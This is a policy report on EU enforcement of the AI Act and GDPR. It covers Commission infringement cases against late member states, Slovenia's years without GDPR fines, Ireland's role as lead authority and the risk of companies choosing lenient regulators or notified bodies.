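| NIS2 Directive (cybersecurity) | 17 October 2024 | November 2024, to 23 countries | 6 weeks | Reasoned opinions to 19 countries in May 2025 |
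| Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 | April 2024, to 6 countries | 10 weeks | Decision to sue 5 countries in May 2025 |
| Data Governance Act | 24 September 2023 | May 2024, to 18 countries | 8 months | Reasoned opinions to 10 countries in December 2024 |
| Deforestation Regulation | 30 December 2023 | November 2026, to 4 countries | Almost 3 years | Replies due in January 2027 |
| AI Act | 2 August 2025 | None known by early December 2026 | 16 months so far | |

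In March 2025, five countries were fined in the whistleblower cases after a single round in court. Germany had to pay €34 million, Czechia €2.3 million, Hungary €1.75 million, Estonia €500,000 and Luxembourg €375,000. Estonia also had to pay €1,500 for each further day of delay. The fines came a little over three years after the missed deadline.

The gap between the DSA and the Deforestation Regulation probably has to do with when companies' duties began. The DSA began to apply in full on the day the coordinators were due, so people had nobody to turn to until one was appointed. Lawmakers postponed companies' duties under the Deforestation Regulation twice, the second time to 30 December 2026 for larger firms. The Commission sent its letters six weeks before that date. It seems to care more about whether an authority has work to do yet than about whether a government has missed a deadline.

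### Has the Commission opened a case over the AI Act?

The European Commission does not seem to have opened a case over missing AI authorities. In April 2026 its website still warned that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure" against countries that missed the deadline, and mentioned no case already under way. The letters it sent in September 2026 concerned directives that governments were late in implementing. In November it pursued governments for not naming authorities under the Deforestation Regulation. A letter over the AI Act could have attracted little attention among the many cases in each round of decisions, but a case against a dozen or more countries would be hard to miss.

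The Commission may also be pressing governments in private. It often raises a problem with a ministry informally before it sends a formal letter, and outsiders rarely learn of these exchanges.

The Commission has probably held back partly because the Act was being amended. It proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, three and a half months after the deadline for naming authorities. Until lawmakers adopted it in July 2026, governments did not know exactly which systems their authorities would supervise. A ministry could reasonably say that it did not want to put a bill through parliament and then change it a few months later. But the Omnibus did not extend the deadline for naming authorities, and several countries passed their laws without waiting for it. Now that the amended text is in force, governments that are still late can no longer justify their delay this way.

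The Act's timetable probably mattered at least as much. A letter in 2025 would have been about preparation, because most surveillance powers were still a year away. This fits how the Commission handled the Deforestation Regulation, although in that case it acted before companies' main duties began.

The number of late countries is a weaker explanation. Eighteen governments had not finished naming their authorities in June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but the Commission has written to more governments than that at once, for example to 23 over NIS2. It also does not usually spare large countries. Germany received the largest of the whistleblower fines.

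Politics may contribute to the delay. The Commission has spent much of the past year trying to simplify EU digital rules, and suing governments over one of the most contested of them would be hard to reconcile with that effort. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that critics in the EU were also attacking the pace and resources of the Commission's own enforcement of the Act. A government accused of understaffing its regulator would be quick to point to that criticism. There is no direct evidence that these concerns have held the Commission back, however, and the timetable and the amendment explain most of the delay.

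These two explanations become less plausible every month. If Belgium or Austria still has no authority in spring 2027 and the Commission has not sent a letter, it will be much harder to believe that the Commission was only waiting for the right moment.

### How long a case would take from now

In its DSA case against Spain, the Commission took almost 17 months to go from sending a letter to filing the case. If it sent letters over the AI Act in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, a case would reach the Court around June 2028. By then, the rules on high-risk systems for hiring and education would have applied for six months.

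The Court took between 13 months and two years to decide the whistleblower cases. At that speed, the first AI Act judgment would come between mid-2029 and mid-2030. The Commission would then have to send another letter and win a second case, so a fine before 2031 is unlikely.

The Commission could go faster by sending the reasoned opinion soon after the two-month reply period ends and filing the case within weeks of deciding to sue. There is little reason to wait seven months when the government does not dispute the breach. These changes might bring the first judgment forward by a year. But a government that named its authority and gave it full powers shortly before that judgment would still pay only the costs of the case, even if it was four years late.

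## What late and underfunded authorities did to the GDPR

A government can neglect its AI authority for years without paying a fine. The best evidence of what companies do in the meantime comes from the GDPR, which began to apply on 25 May 2018. Like the AI Act, it binds companies directly but relies on national authorities and partly on national law. Slovenia's law was more than four and a half years late, and most data protection authorities say they are short of money or staff.

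The GDPR had two advantages over the AI Act. A 1995 EU directive had already required member states to have data protection authorities, so in 2018 each had one, with an office, staff and open cases. The GDPR also gives these authorities the power to fine, which the AI Act leaves to national law. Delay should therefore have done less damage under the GDPR than it will under the AI Act.

### Slovenia's years without GDPR fines

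Slovenia's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner, had 43 employees in 2018. The national data protection act dated from 2004, and the GDPR had replaced most of it. The first draft of a new act came out in 2017, but parliament did not adopt one until 15 December 2022, according to the lawyers Frantar and Gajšek. The new act took effect on 26 January 2023.

Until then the Commissioner could not impose GDPR fines, even though the GDPR is directly binding and provides for them. The law firm activeMind.legal, in *Sanctions and penalties under Slovenian data protection law*, attributes this to the very narrow legal basis in Slovenia's act on the Information Commissioner. An AI authority without a national penalty law would have an even weaker case for imposing fines.

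The Commissioner could still give orders. Its *Evaluation of the GDPR under Article 97* reports that by late 2019 it had ordered some companies to answer people's requests about their data and others to bring their processing into line with the GDPR, and had limited or banned some processing. It could also impose fines under the remaining parts of the 2004 act, which covered subjects such as video surveillance. Wolf Theiss, another law firm, puts those fines at €4,170 to €12,510.

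For years it was unclear whether anyone could be fined for breaking the GDPR itself. Most lawyers at first thought it was impossible, according to Frantar and Gajšek, but in 2021 leading courts accepted that such breaches could carry the old act's lower fines. The Commissioner described its powers more narrowly in October 2023, writing that before the new law it could fine only for breaches of the old act's provisions that the GDPR had not replaced.

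The authority made that statement in its answers for the European Commission's *Report on the application of the GDPR under Article 97* (2023). The answers also show how much it did without GDPR fines.

| Year | Complaints received | Investigations on its own initiative | Warnings and reprimands | Orders, bans and similar measures | Fines under the old act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 648 | 90 | 73 | 1 | 20 |
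| 2019 | 1,136 | 37 | 85 | 14 | 44 |
| 2020 | 1,208 | 151 | 127 | 22 | 58 |
| 2021 | 1,299 | 48 | 76 | 27 | 18 |
| 2022 | 1,188 | 31 | 176 | 20 | 75 |

The authority kept working, and said it needed few orders because the vast majority of organisations fixed the problem during the procedure. But this is its own assessment and covers only the organisations it examined. Even if each of the 215 fines had been €12,510, they would have come to about €2.7 million in total, while the GDPR allows a fine of €20 million or more for a single serious breach. A fine of €12,510 would hurt a small shop but could be a minor cost for a bank.

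The European Commission waited almost four years before sending Slovenia a formal letter in February 2022. It followed with a reasoned opinion on 15 July, according to *EU issues Reasoned Opinion on Slovenia for failure to implement the GDPR* in Privacy Laws & Business. By then Slovenia was the only member state without a law implementing the GDPR. Its parliament adopted one five months later. Horvat Kous, in *Slovenia finally adopts a new Data Protection Act*, thinks the Commission's pressure may have had some influence. It is hard to say how much, because a new government had also taken office in June 2022.

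Slovenia's new GDPR fines apply to breaches before January 2023 only if they are the more lenient option, according to Wolf Theiss, and they almost never are. The Commissioner opened its first penalty proceedings under the GDPR in 2023, and only for breaches after 26 January of that year (Informacijski pooblaščenec, *Letno poročilo 2023*). A company that broke the GDPR in 2019 and stopped in 2022 has therefore permanently escaped GDPR fines in Slovenia. The general rules on retroactive penalties would lead one to expect the same result under the AI Act.

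Nine months after the law took effect, the authority had still not concluded a single GDPR penalty case. In October 2024 it fined Fovella, the owner of the Dodo Pizza franchise in Slovenia, €25,000 for unlawfully monitoring its employees, according to DataGuidance's *Slovenia*. The fine was about twice the old maximum.

Greece and Portugal also passed their GDPR laws late, though before Slovenia. Belgium was late in appointing its authority's leaders, a delay that a list of named authorities would not show. Poland's new AI commission could have the same problem.

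### Websites cut back, then drifted back

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examines companies' response to the GDPR through websites' use of outside technology vendors. When someone opens a news site, the browser usually contacts other companies that supply advertising, count visitors or host videos. These vendors receive personal data such as IP addresses and often place cookies. The GDPR requires companies to limit the personal data they process, so using fewer vendors is one way for a site to comply.

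The researchers took the 2,000 most popular sites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, the United States and Canada, plus the 2,000 most popular worldwide. After they removed duplicates and sites that never loaded, 27,303 remained. They scanned these 14 times between May and December 2018 through a connection that made the browser appear to be in France. The software recorded every outside company that each homepage contacted.

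Just before the GDPR applied, the average site used 14.5 vendors. One week later it used 12.4, a fall of 14.9%. About three-quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, so most sites seem to have waited until the last moment. By the end of the year, the average had returned to its earlier level. Use of advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, fell by 24% in the first week and was still 6% lower in December.

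No EU regulator fined a website over these practices until December 2020, when the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Johnson and colleagues think it possible that sites complied while they expected enforcement and relaxed when none came, but they call this speculation.

They tested several other explanations for the rebound. Some sites installed consent tools and then added vendors, but this accounts for only about 1.4% of it. Vendors that left the market and came back account for about 2%. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR, and if that growth continued, it would explain roughly a fifth. Much of the rest may come from new products, because only a third of the connections that sites cut in the first week had returned by December, and most of the growth came from vendors that the site had not used before the GDPR. A site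 that was undoing its compliance would more likely have gone back to its old vendors.

The study also has no control group, because websites outside the EU had to comply if they targeted Europeans, and many sites changed how they treated visitors everywhere. The researchers could only compare the same sites before and after the deadline, which is a much better way to identify the cause of a sudden drop within days than of a slow rise over six months. The GDPR therefore probably caused the drop, but there is much less evidence that weak enforcement caused the rebound.

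### Did strict regulators make a difference?

If expected enforcement matters, sites in countries with strict regulators should have complied more. Johnson and colleagues measured strictness with a 2008 survey that asked 4,835 organisations handling personal data how strict their national regulator was compared with others in the EU. By this measure, Germany and Sweden had the strictest regulators, and Bulgaria and Greece had the most lenient.

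The differences were modest. Sites with visitors mainly from stricter countries added back fewer vendors later in the year, as one would expect, but the paper is inconsistent about which group cut more in the first week. Once the researchers accounted for other features such as a site's popularity and number of adverts, strictness had no statistically significant effect on either the initial cut or the later trend.

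A ten-year-old survey of opinions is a poor measure of what a website owner feared in 2018, so this result does not show that regulators are irrelevant. The researchers mention two other studies that used the same survey and found that the GDPR's effects on technology investment and on websites' recorded traffic and revenue did vary with strictness. Slovenia would offer a cleaner test, since its authority could give orders but not impose GDPR fines. Comparing Slovenian companies with similar ones in Austria or Croatia could show how much the fines themselves matter.

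The size of the possible fine also seems to have mattered. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. The maximum fine is a percentage of worldwide turnover, so a mainly American site risked a large fine over a small part of its audience. Another explanation is that such a site loses very little by showing its few European visitors fewer adverts, and both reasons probably played a part.

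Fear of a fine cannot fully explain why websites had fewer connections to technology providers after the GDPR, however. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European privacy law and global markets for data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that these connections fell even among sites that served audiences outside the EU and did not have to comply. Some owners of those sites may have misunderstood the law, and others may have found it easier to run one version of a site for everyone.

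The best evidence that enforcement matters comes from France in 2021. Websites again reduced their use of vendors around the CNIL's compliance deadline, which came a few months after its first large cookie fines. But Johnson and colleagues found a similar fall in autumn 2020, when the advertising industry introduced a new version of its own consent rules. Websites apparently react to a well-publicised date and clear instructions, whether from a regulator or a trade association.

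Research on other laws suggests that publicizing a penalty can improve compliance at other companies. The economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases in which the American workplace-safety agency named employers it had fined. He estimated that one press release improved compliance at similar workplaces nearby as much as 210 inspections would have. If this also holds for AI, a country without an authority loses both the cases that authority would have brought and the local examples that would have led other companies to check their own systems.

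### Bigger budgets, and more work

Slovenia's problem was mainly legal, but elsewhere authorities with full powers have often lacked the staff to use them. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities coordinate their work, collected figures on budgets, staff and cases from across the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein for its contribution to the Commission's second review of the GDPR (EDPB (2023)).

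Nearly all the authorities' budgets grew. Of the 28 authorities with complete figures, only Greece's expected less money in 2024 than it had in 2020. Ireland's staff was due to grow from 145 to 260 and Poland's from 254 to 344. But the budget figures are not adjusted for inflation. The Hungarian authority's budget rose by 11% while prices in Hungary rose by far more, so its budget probably fell in real terms.

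| Country | Change in budget, 2020–2024 | Average months to close a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | +62% | 10.2 |
| France | +39% | 6 |
| Greece | −15% | 5.2 |
| Hungary | +11% | 13 |
| Ireland | +64% | 5.5 |
| Portugal | +25% | Not given |
| Romania | +48% | 18 |
| Slovenia | +17% | Not recorded |
| Sweden | +58% | 2.4 |

Greece closed complaints in about half the time Belgium needed, although Greece's budget had shrunk and Belgium's had grown by more than half. So money alone does not determine speed, but the comparison is rough because Belgium's average covers only files opened in 2022 and 2023, and authorities define complaints differently. Until 2023, Slovenia counted every message that alleged an irregularity. Its new law requires a signed complaint with certain details, and the count fell from 1,188 in 2022 to 242 in roughly the first ten months of 2023. Counts of complaints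 about AI could also mislead if authorities define complaints differently.

In 2023, 20 data protection authorities said they had too little money and 23 said they had too few staff. More than half told the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) that they were not properly equipped to work with other authorities on cross-border cases. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 staff members from authorities in all 27 member states for *GDPR in practice* (2024) to find out how this affected their work.

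Many authorities said that complaints take up time their staff would otherwise spend on investigations of their own, because the GDPR obliges them to deal with every complaint, including trivial ones. One authority expected more than 20,000 complaints in a year, and two said they could not keep up with the duty to answer each one. In two countries, staff could investigate only in the capital because travel cost too much. Authorities that can do few investigations of their own learn mainly about breaches that people notice and report, and so miss many of the more technical ones.

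About two-thirds of the staff at Slovenia's authority, the Informacijski pooblaščenec, work on data protection, and in 2022 there were roughly 36 complaints for each of them. The same people also give advice. In 2021 the authority advised 3,647 people and organisations and wrote 1,471 opinions.

Staff have an interest in saying they need more colleagues, and FRA did not check their statements, but outside reviews in at least two countries support them. In Lithuania, the justice ministry audited the authority and concluded in 2021 that it would need twice its staff to do its job. In the Netherlands, three studies commissioned by the justice ministry confirmed that the authority had financial problems.

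Some authorities improved without waiting for more money. The Danish authority mapped out how it handled cases and removed unnecessary steps. A case took two to four years in 2015 but less than one year in 2022, which left the authority more time for advice and public information.

Giving authorities technical expertise is harder than giving them more time. In 2020 only six national authorities had more than ten specialist technology investigators, and seven had two or fewer, according to Brave (2020). Brave makes a privacy-focused web browser and wants stricter enforcement, but FRA's later interviews also found a shortage. Staff in almost ten countries said they had too few IT specialists, and at least eight authorities reported that specialists they had trained left for better-paid private jobs.

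A bigger budget does not necessarily bring more staff. The Slovenian data protection authority's budget for 2026 is €3.64 million, 62% more than in 2019. But in its most recent annual report, from May 2025, it reported 45 employees, two fewer than in 2019, according to CMS. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur also plans 45 posts to supervise AI, in a country with about 40 times as many people.

### What to expect from the AI Act

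Judging by Slovenia's experience, an AI authority that has no penalty law yet can probably get many companies to fix a problem by contacting them and, if necessary, issuing an order. Belgium and Austria have no authority to do this. Even with years of experience, Slovenia's authority needed more than nine months under its new law to conclude a penalty case, and a newly created AI authority would probably take longer. If Belgium passes its law in early 2027, its first fine is unlikely before 2028.

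The website study is a better guide to AI duties that outsiders can check. They can check the marks on AI-made images much as they can check a site's vendors, so researchers could repeat the test after six months to see whether companies have returned to their earlier practices. Outsiders will not be able to see the paperwork behind high-risk systems, so weak enforcement may do more harm there than it did with website vendors.

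The temptation to return to non-compliance will also vary more. Advertising prices fall by about half when a site cannot use cookies to identify visitors, which gave websites a strong reason to bring vendors back. Most employers would lose little by giving up software that reads workers' emotions, so many will probably obey that ban even where nobody enforces it. A company whose only product is a nudification app would have to close to comply, and a deadline alone is unlikely to make it do so.

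AI authorities have one advantage over data protection authorities, which must deal with every privacy complaint. The AI Act requires AI authorities only to take complaints into account, so a small team can set aside minor ones and focus on the most dangerous systems, though some complainants will get no answer. This freedom will help less in countries such as Luxembourg that plan to give AI supervision to the data protection authority. Its staff will still have to deal with every privacy complaint, so AI cases will tend to wait unless the government pays for separate AI posts.

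## Whether companies choose weak regulators

Slovenia's years without GDPR fines mattered mainly to people and companies in Slovenia. A slow authority in Ireland affects people throughout the EU, because Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have their European headquarters there and the GDPR puts one country's authority in charge of each company. This gives companies a reason to base themselves where the regulator is most lenient, a practice called forum-shopping. There is good evidence that some large companies have benefited from being in Ireland, but very little evidence that they went there because of its privacy regulator. Under the AI Act, companies have less to gain from choosing a country, with an important exception for products that need a certificate.

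### How a company gets a lead authority

When a company's use of personal data affects people in several EU member states, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, considers that this office counts only if it decides why and how the company uses the data. If those decisions are made in California, the company has no lead authority, and every national authority can act against it.

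Suppose someone in Antwerp complains to the Belgian authority about Google. The Belgian authority passes the complaint to the Irish authority, which investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority rejects a serious objection, the Board settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it can't reach two-thirds in time. The Irish authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

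This system spares companies from answering to 27 authorities about the same product. It also lets the other authorities correct a draft they find too mild, but only once the draft exists. *5 years* (Ryan, 2023), a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), describes Ireland as the bottleneck for this reason. Of the cross-border complaints that reached Ireland, 87% concerned just eight companies, including Meta, Google and Airbnb.

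### Almost eight years for one Google case

In November 2018, consumer groups in several countries complained to their national authorities about how Google tracked people's location. The complaints went to Ireland, according to BEUC's *Google in cross hairs of Irish data protection authority for location tracking* (2020), a press release from the groups' European umbrella organisation. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2020) opened an inquiry on 4 February 2020, more than a year after the complaints. Two years after complaining, the groups still did not know when to expect a decision, they wrote in BEUC's *Commercial surveillance by Google. Long delay in GDPR complaints*.

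On 21 September 2026, the Irish authority fined Google €403 million and gave it six months to comply, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Google fined €403m by DPC over GDPR violations* (2026). The authority found that from May 2018 to February 2020 Google had processed location data unlawfully and had not told users clearly enough what it was doing. Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026) ranks the fine as the Irish authority's fourth largest and mentions three other open inquiries into Google.

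Google's fine was roughly 0.1% of its parent company's annual revenue, while the GDPR allows up to 4%. Google doesn't have to pay yet, because an Irish court must first confirm the fine. Companies have paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines the Irish authority has imposed, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

A Belgian or French authority that wanted to move faster had to wait for Ireland's draft, although Google might have faced a long investigation and appeal in any country.

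### Is the Irish authority lenient or just slow?

ICCL's *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* reported that there were 164 such cases. The Irish authority called the statistics inaccurate and said it had resolved more than 600 of over 1,200 cross-border complaints.

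The two sides were counting different things. In Ireland, complaints usually end without a decision on whether the company broke the law. Ryan found in the authority's own statistics that it closed 83% of cross-border complaints through amicable resolution. The complainant may get what they wanted, such as a copy of their data, but other users gain nothing unless the company also changes its general practice.

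ICCL's best-known figure is that the Board overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in cross-border investigations. About two weeks after publication, the Board added a missing decision to its public register and ICCL lowered the figure to 67%, according to ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023). These percentages fit six decisions out of eight and then six out of nine, which is a tiny sample. Other authorities also have more reason to object to a draft decision about Facebook than to one about a small hotel chain, so Irish drafts would attract more objections even if they were no milder than everyone else's.

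The disputes were substantial, however. In a case about Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, Ireland proposed to stop the transfers but not fine Meta. Other authorities objected, and the Board insisted on a fine, which came to €1.2 billion and is still the largest under the GDPR. When the Board told Ireland to carry out new investigations of Meta, the Irish authority challenged the instruction in the EU's General Court and lost, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*.

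Open conflict has decreased recently. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2024* says that no other authority objected to its findings in the four large inquiries it concluded that year. The Commission's drafts may have become stricter after the earlier defeats, or these cases may have been less controversial.

*Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) uses the Board's statistics for 2018 to 2023 to compare how often authorities impose fines. It was published by noyb, a privacy group that has brought many of the complaints against Meta. The table adds some of the companies that Ryan listed under each authority in 2023.

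| Country | Share of cases that ended in a fine | Companies under its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.03% | Netflix, Uber, Snap, Zoom |
| France | 0.10% | Criteo, IBM, Ubisoft |
| Sweden | 0.25% | Spotify |
| Ireland | 0.26% | Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok |
| Average of all authorities | 1.3% | |
| Slovakia | 6.84% | None listed |

By this measure Ireland is well below average, but France and the Netherlands fine even less often. The measure is flawed because authorities count cases differently, and because an authority that often fines small shops will look stricter than one that spends years on a single case against Meta.

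Helen Dixon, then head of the Irish authority, defended its record in 2023 by saying that it had concluded 17 large inquiries the year before and imposed more than €1 billion in fines, two-thirds of the European total, RTÉ reported. By January 2026, Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion of the €7.1 billion in fines counted in DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Nine of the ten largest fines are now Irish, according to CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026*, after a Luxembourg court set aside Amazon's €746 million fine in March.

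noyb replies that almost €1.6 billion of Ireland's total came from two Meta cases in which the Board had to step in, and that little would be left without them. This is an exaggeration. noyb puts Irish fines at an average of €476 million a year from 2018 to 2023, which makes nearly €2.9 billion over the six years, so about €1.3 billion would remain. Even so, the totals say little about strictness. Ireland supervises several of the world's largest companies, and GDPR fines depend partly on turnover.

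It is much easier to show that the Irish regulator is slow than that it is lenient. Its budget was among the five largest in 2022, so a lack of money doesn't obviously explain the delays. The Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* (2026) reports that lawyers at a May 2026 conference where Dixon spoke heard that some of the biggest cases were still unresolved. A company that earns money from a disputed practice can benefit almost as much from a decision that takes six years as from a lenient one.

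### Tax, language and offices older than the GDPR

Most of the companies in question were in Ireland long before the GDPR. Apple opened a factory in Cork in 1980, Microsoft arrived in 1985, Google chose Dublin in 2003 and Facebook followed in 2008. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, so none of these four could have known when they arrived that the Irish authority would lead cases for the whole EU.

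The dates do not completely rule out forum-shopping. Location already mattered under the older 1995 directive, and Facebook argued for years that only the Irish authority could supervise it. A careful lawyer could have seen some advantage in Dublin in 2008. But the advantage was smaller and less certain, because there was no lead authority and other countries' regulators kept bringing cases.

Tax explains the pattern better. Ireland has had a 12.5% corporate tax rate since 2003, and large groups only began paying 15% in 2024. The big American companies that went elsewhere often chose Luxembourg, as Amazon and PayPal did, or the Netherlands, as Netflix and Uber did. Both countries were long known for favourable tax arrangements for multinationals. The Dutch authority's very low rate of fines could also have appealed to companies, but only if they had predicted it.

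Language probably helped too, since American managers can work in English in Dublin. But it can't be the main reason, because until Brexit the United Kingdom offered the same language and a much larger market inside the EU. Ireland also had low tax and, as more companies arrived, a large pool of experienced staff. Companies had so many good reasons to be there that it is hard to tell whether the privacy regulator made any difference.

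Whether Facebook chose Ireland for its regulator or simply benefited later matters a lot to governments, though it makes little difference to users. If companies move to wherever supervision is weakest, a stricter Irish authority would drive them to another country, and governments would have a reason to compete by being lenient. But if companies stay for tax and staff, the EU can solve much of the problem by making one authority faster. The evidence favours the second view, because the large platforms have kept their headquarters in Ireland even though it has imposed billions in fines since 2021.

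### OpenAI moves to Dublin

OpenAI is a better test because it chose Ireland when the GDPR was already well understood. It announced a Dublin office in 2023. At the end of that year, it told European users that its Irish subsidiary would become their data controller, the company legally responsible for their data, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office* (2024). The change took effect on 15 February 2024.

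Until that day, any national authority could investigate OpenAI independently, and several were doing so. Afterwards, Ireland was expected to lead, as The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* explains. Because of the move, the Dutch authority transferred a complaint about OpenAI, which it had received in October 2023, to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in April 2024, according to the amicable settlement the commission published (2025). A court also overturned Italy's €15 million fine because of the move.

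OpenAI benefited from having a lead authority, but it would have had one in any member state where its office made the relevant decisions. A wish to deal with one regulator instead of 27 explains why OpenAI set up a legally responsible subsidiary in the EU, but not why it picked Ireland. No public evidence shows that the Irish authority's reputation influenced the choice, and Dublin offered OpenAI the same advantages it offered Google.

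There were doubts about how much the Dublin office decided. Techzine's *OpenAI’s new Dublin office does not resolve any privacy concerns* found only five job openings there. If OpenAI still made the important decisions about ChatGPT in San Francisco, other authorities could have argued, on the Board's reading of the GDPR, that it had no main establishment in the EU. The Irish authority accepted the role anyway.

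TikTok made a similar move in 2020, in the middle of a Dutch investigation. The Dutch authority fined it €750,000 for a breach that had already ended and left the rest to Ireland. Ireland has since fined TikTok €345 million and €530 million, and TikTok is appealing the €530 million fine. If TikTok moved in the hope of lenient treatment, it miscalculated, though it did gain several years before the Irish fines.

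### What other authorities can do without the lead

The Belgian privacy authority sued Facebook in 2015 for using cookies and "Like" buttons to track people's browsing, even when they had no Facebook account. A Brussels court ruled against Facebook in February 2018, and Facebook appealed. The GDPR began to apply three months after the ruling, which raised the question of whether the Belgian authority could continue the case without the Irish regulator.

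The EU's highest court ruled in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-645/19 Facebook Ireland and Others* (2021) that, as a rule, only the lead authority can decide that a company's cross-border processing breaks the GDPR. Another authority can act if the matter mainly concerns its own country or if it urgently needs to take temporary measures. It can then also go to court, even if the company has no office in its country. Belgium could pursue breaches from before May 2018 under the old directive, but it needed one of the exceptions for anything later.

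The judgment also bars the lead authority from ignoring other authorities' views, and a reasoned objection from one of them blocks its draft at least temporarily. But the Court set no deadline for producing a draft, so the judgment did little about delay.

The GDPR requires each country to give its authority the power to go to court. In the same ruling, the Court held that an authority can rely on this provision directly, even if its parliament has not yet written it into national law.

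Some national rules fall outside the lead-authority system. In September 2025, the French authority fined Google €325 million over cookies and over advertisements placed between emails, and the European Data Protection Board's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* lists this as a national case. France could act alone because the rules on cookies and unwanted advertising come from a different EU directive, so a headquarters in Dublin does not protect a company from French enforcement of those rules.

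### Deadlines from April 2027

The European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) now give a lead authority 15 months to send the other authorities a draft decision, with one extension of up to 12 months for complex cases. If those limits had applied when Ireland opened its Google inquiry in February 2020, the draft would have been due in May 2021, or by May 2022 with the full extension.

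Other authorities will also be able to influence cases earlier. Within three months, the lead authority must send them a summary of the main facts and legal issues, and they have four weeks to comment. If they still disagree about the scope of a complaint-based investigation, the lead authority must ask the Board to decide. Until now, an authority that thought Ireland's investigation was too narrow might only have been able to force a decision on its scope years later, when it saw the draft decision.

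The weak point is that the lead authority faces no penalty for missing a deadline, and its late decision remains valid. If it misses an extended deadline, an authority that has warned of a need to act can take temporary measures in its own country without having to prove urgency. This waiver applies only after an extension, so it doesn't seem to cover cases where the lead authority lets the first 15 months run out without extending them. Other authorities can still try to show that such a case is urgent. Complainants also get a clearer basis for suing an authority that has done nothing.

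The regulation has been in force since 1 January 2026 but applies only to investigations opened after 2 April 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. The 53 cross-border inquiries that Ireland had open at the end of 2025 will therefore continue under the old rules. The deadlines also cover only the steps up to the draft decision, so companies can still spend years contesting a fine in court.

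### The AI Act has no lead country

There is no known measured case of forum-shopping under the AI Act, which is unsurprising because the high-risk rules have not begun and many authorities have only just started work or don't exist yet. But the EU's data protection bodies were already concerned about it while lawmakers were negotiating the Act. They supported an AI office independent of any member state, partly to curb forum-shopping, according to CPO Magazine.

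For most AI systems, companies gain little under the Act by moving to a country with a lenient regulator. A market surveillance authority acts on the territory of its own country, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 153*. Marcelin contrasts this with the GDPR's system of lead authorities. Suppose a company in Vienna sells a hiring tool in Austria, Germany and Italy. The German authority can investigate the tool because it is on sale in Germany, without waiting for a draft decision from the Austrian authority. A lenient Austrian authority would therefore help the company only in Austria. Developers of general-purpose models can't choose a lenient regulator either, because the AI Office alone supervises those models.

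Where a company uses a system can still matter. A call-centre operator with sites in Belgium and Germany could run banned emotion-recognition software only at the Belgian site, where no authority can inspect it under the Act. Few companies would move a call centre for this, but one that already has both sites could choose between them at no extra cost.

### Choosing who certifies the product

The Act gives companies more choice when their product needs a certificate from an independent tester, called a notified body. Under Article 43, the developer of a biometric system that needs such an assessment may choose any notified body approved for the work, in any member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. Makers of medical devices have a similar choice under their own product law. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess the systems themselves.

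A weak national authority can therefore affect more countries through approving testers than through market surveillance. If Belgium never inspects anything, the German authority can still inspect products sold in Germany. But if one country's notifying authority approves a careless tester and fails to monitor it, products with that tester's certificates can be sold in all 27 EU countries. A government without a notifying authority does less damage, since it can't approve any testers.

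The best-known warning is the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer that hired the German notified body TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

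There is no evidence that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland because it was lenient, and PIP deceived the firm. The scandal mainly shows that a certificate is unreliable if the tester sees only what its client wants to show. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt* that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. It had to act only if it had evidence of a problem. The EU has since made surprise visits compulsory for medical devices. An AI developer could deceive a tester in the same way by submitting a different version of its software from the one it sells, and the tester would have to compare the two to notice.

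A 2012 investigation gave better evidence that testers can compete by being lenient. Journalists from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with known design flaws and found a notified body ready to approve it. Companies pay the notified bodies that assess them, so a strict body risks losing clients to a more lenient one.

The AI Act has some protection against companies seeking out the most lenient notified body. A developer must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about the approvals they refuse. So a company can't easily apply to five notified bodies at once and keep the most favorable decision, or hide a refusal from the next one. The Commission and other member states can object before a new notified body starts work, and the Commission can investigate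 one whose competence is in doubt.

None of these rules stops a company from going straight to the tester with the most lenient reputation. But developers can't choose a private tester for some of the most sensitive systems. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system that needs this assessment, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body (Zenner, 2024).

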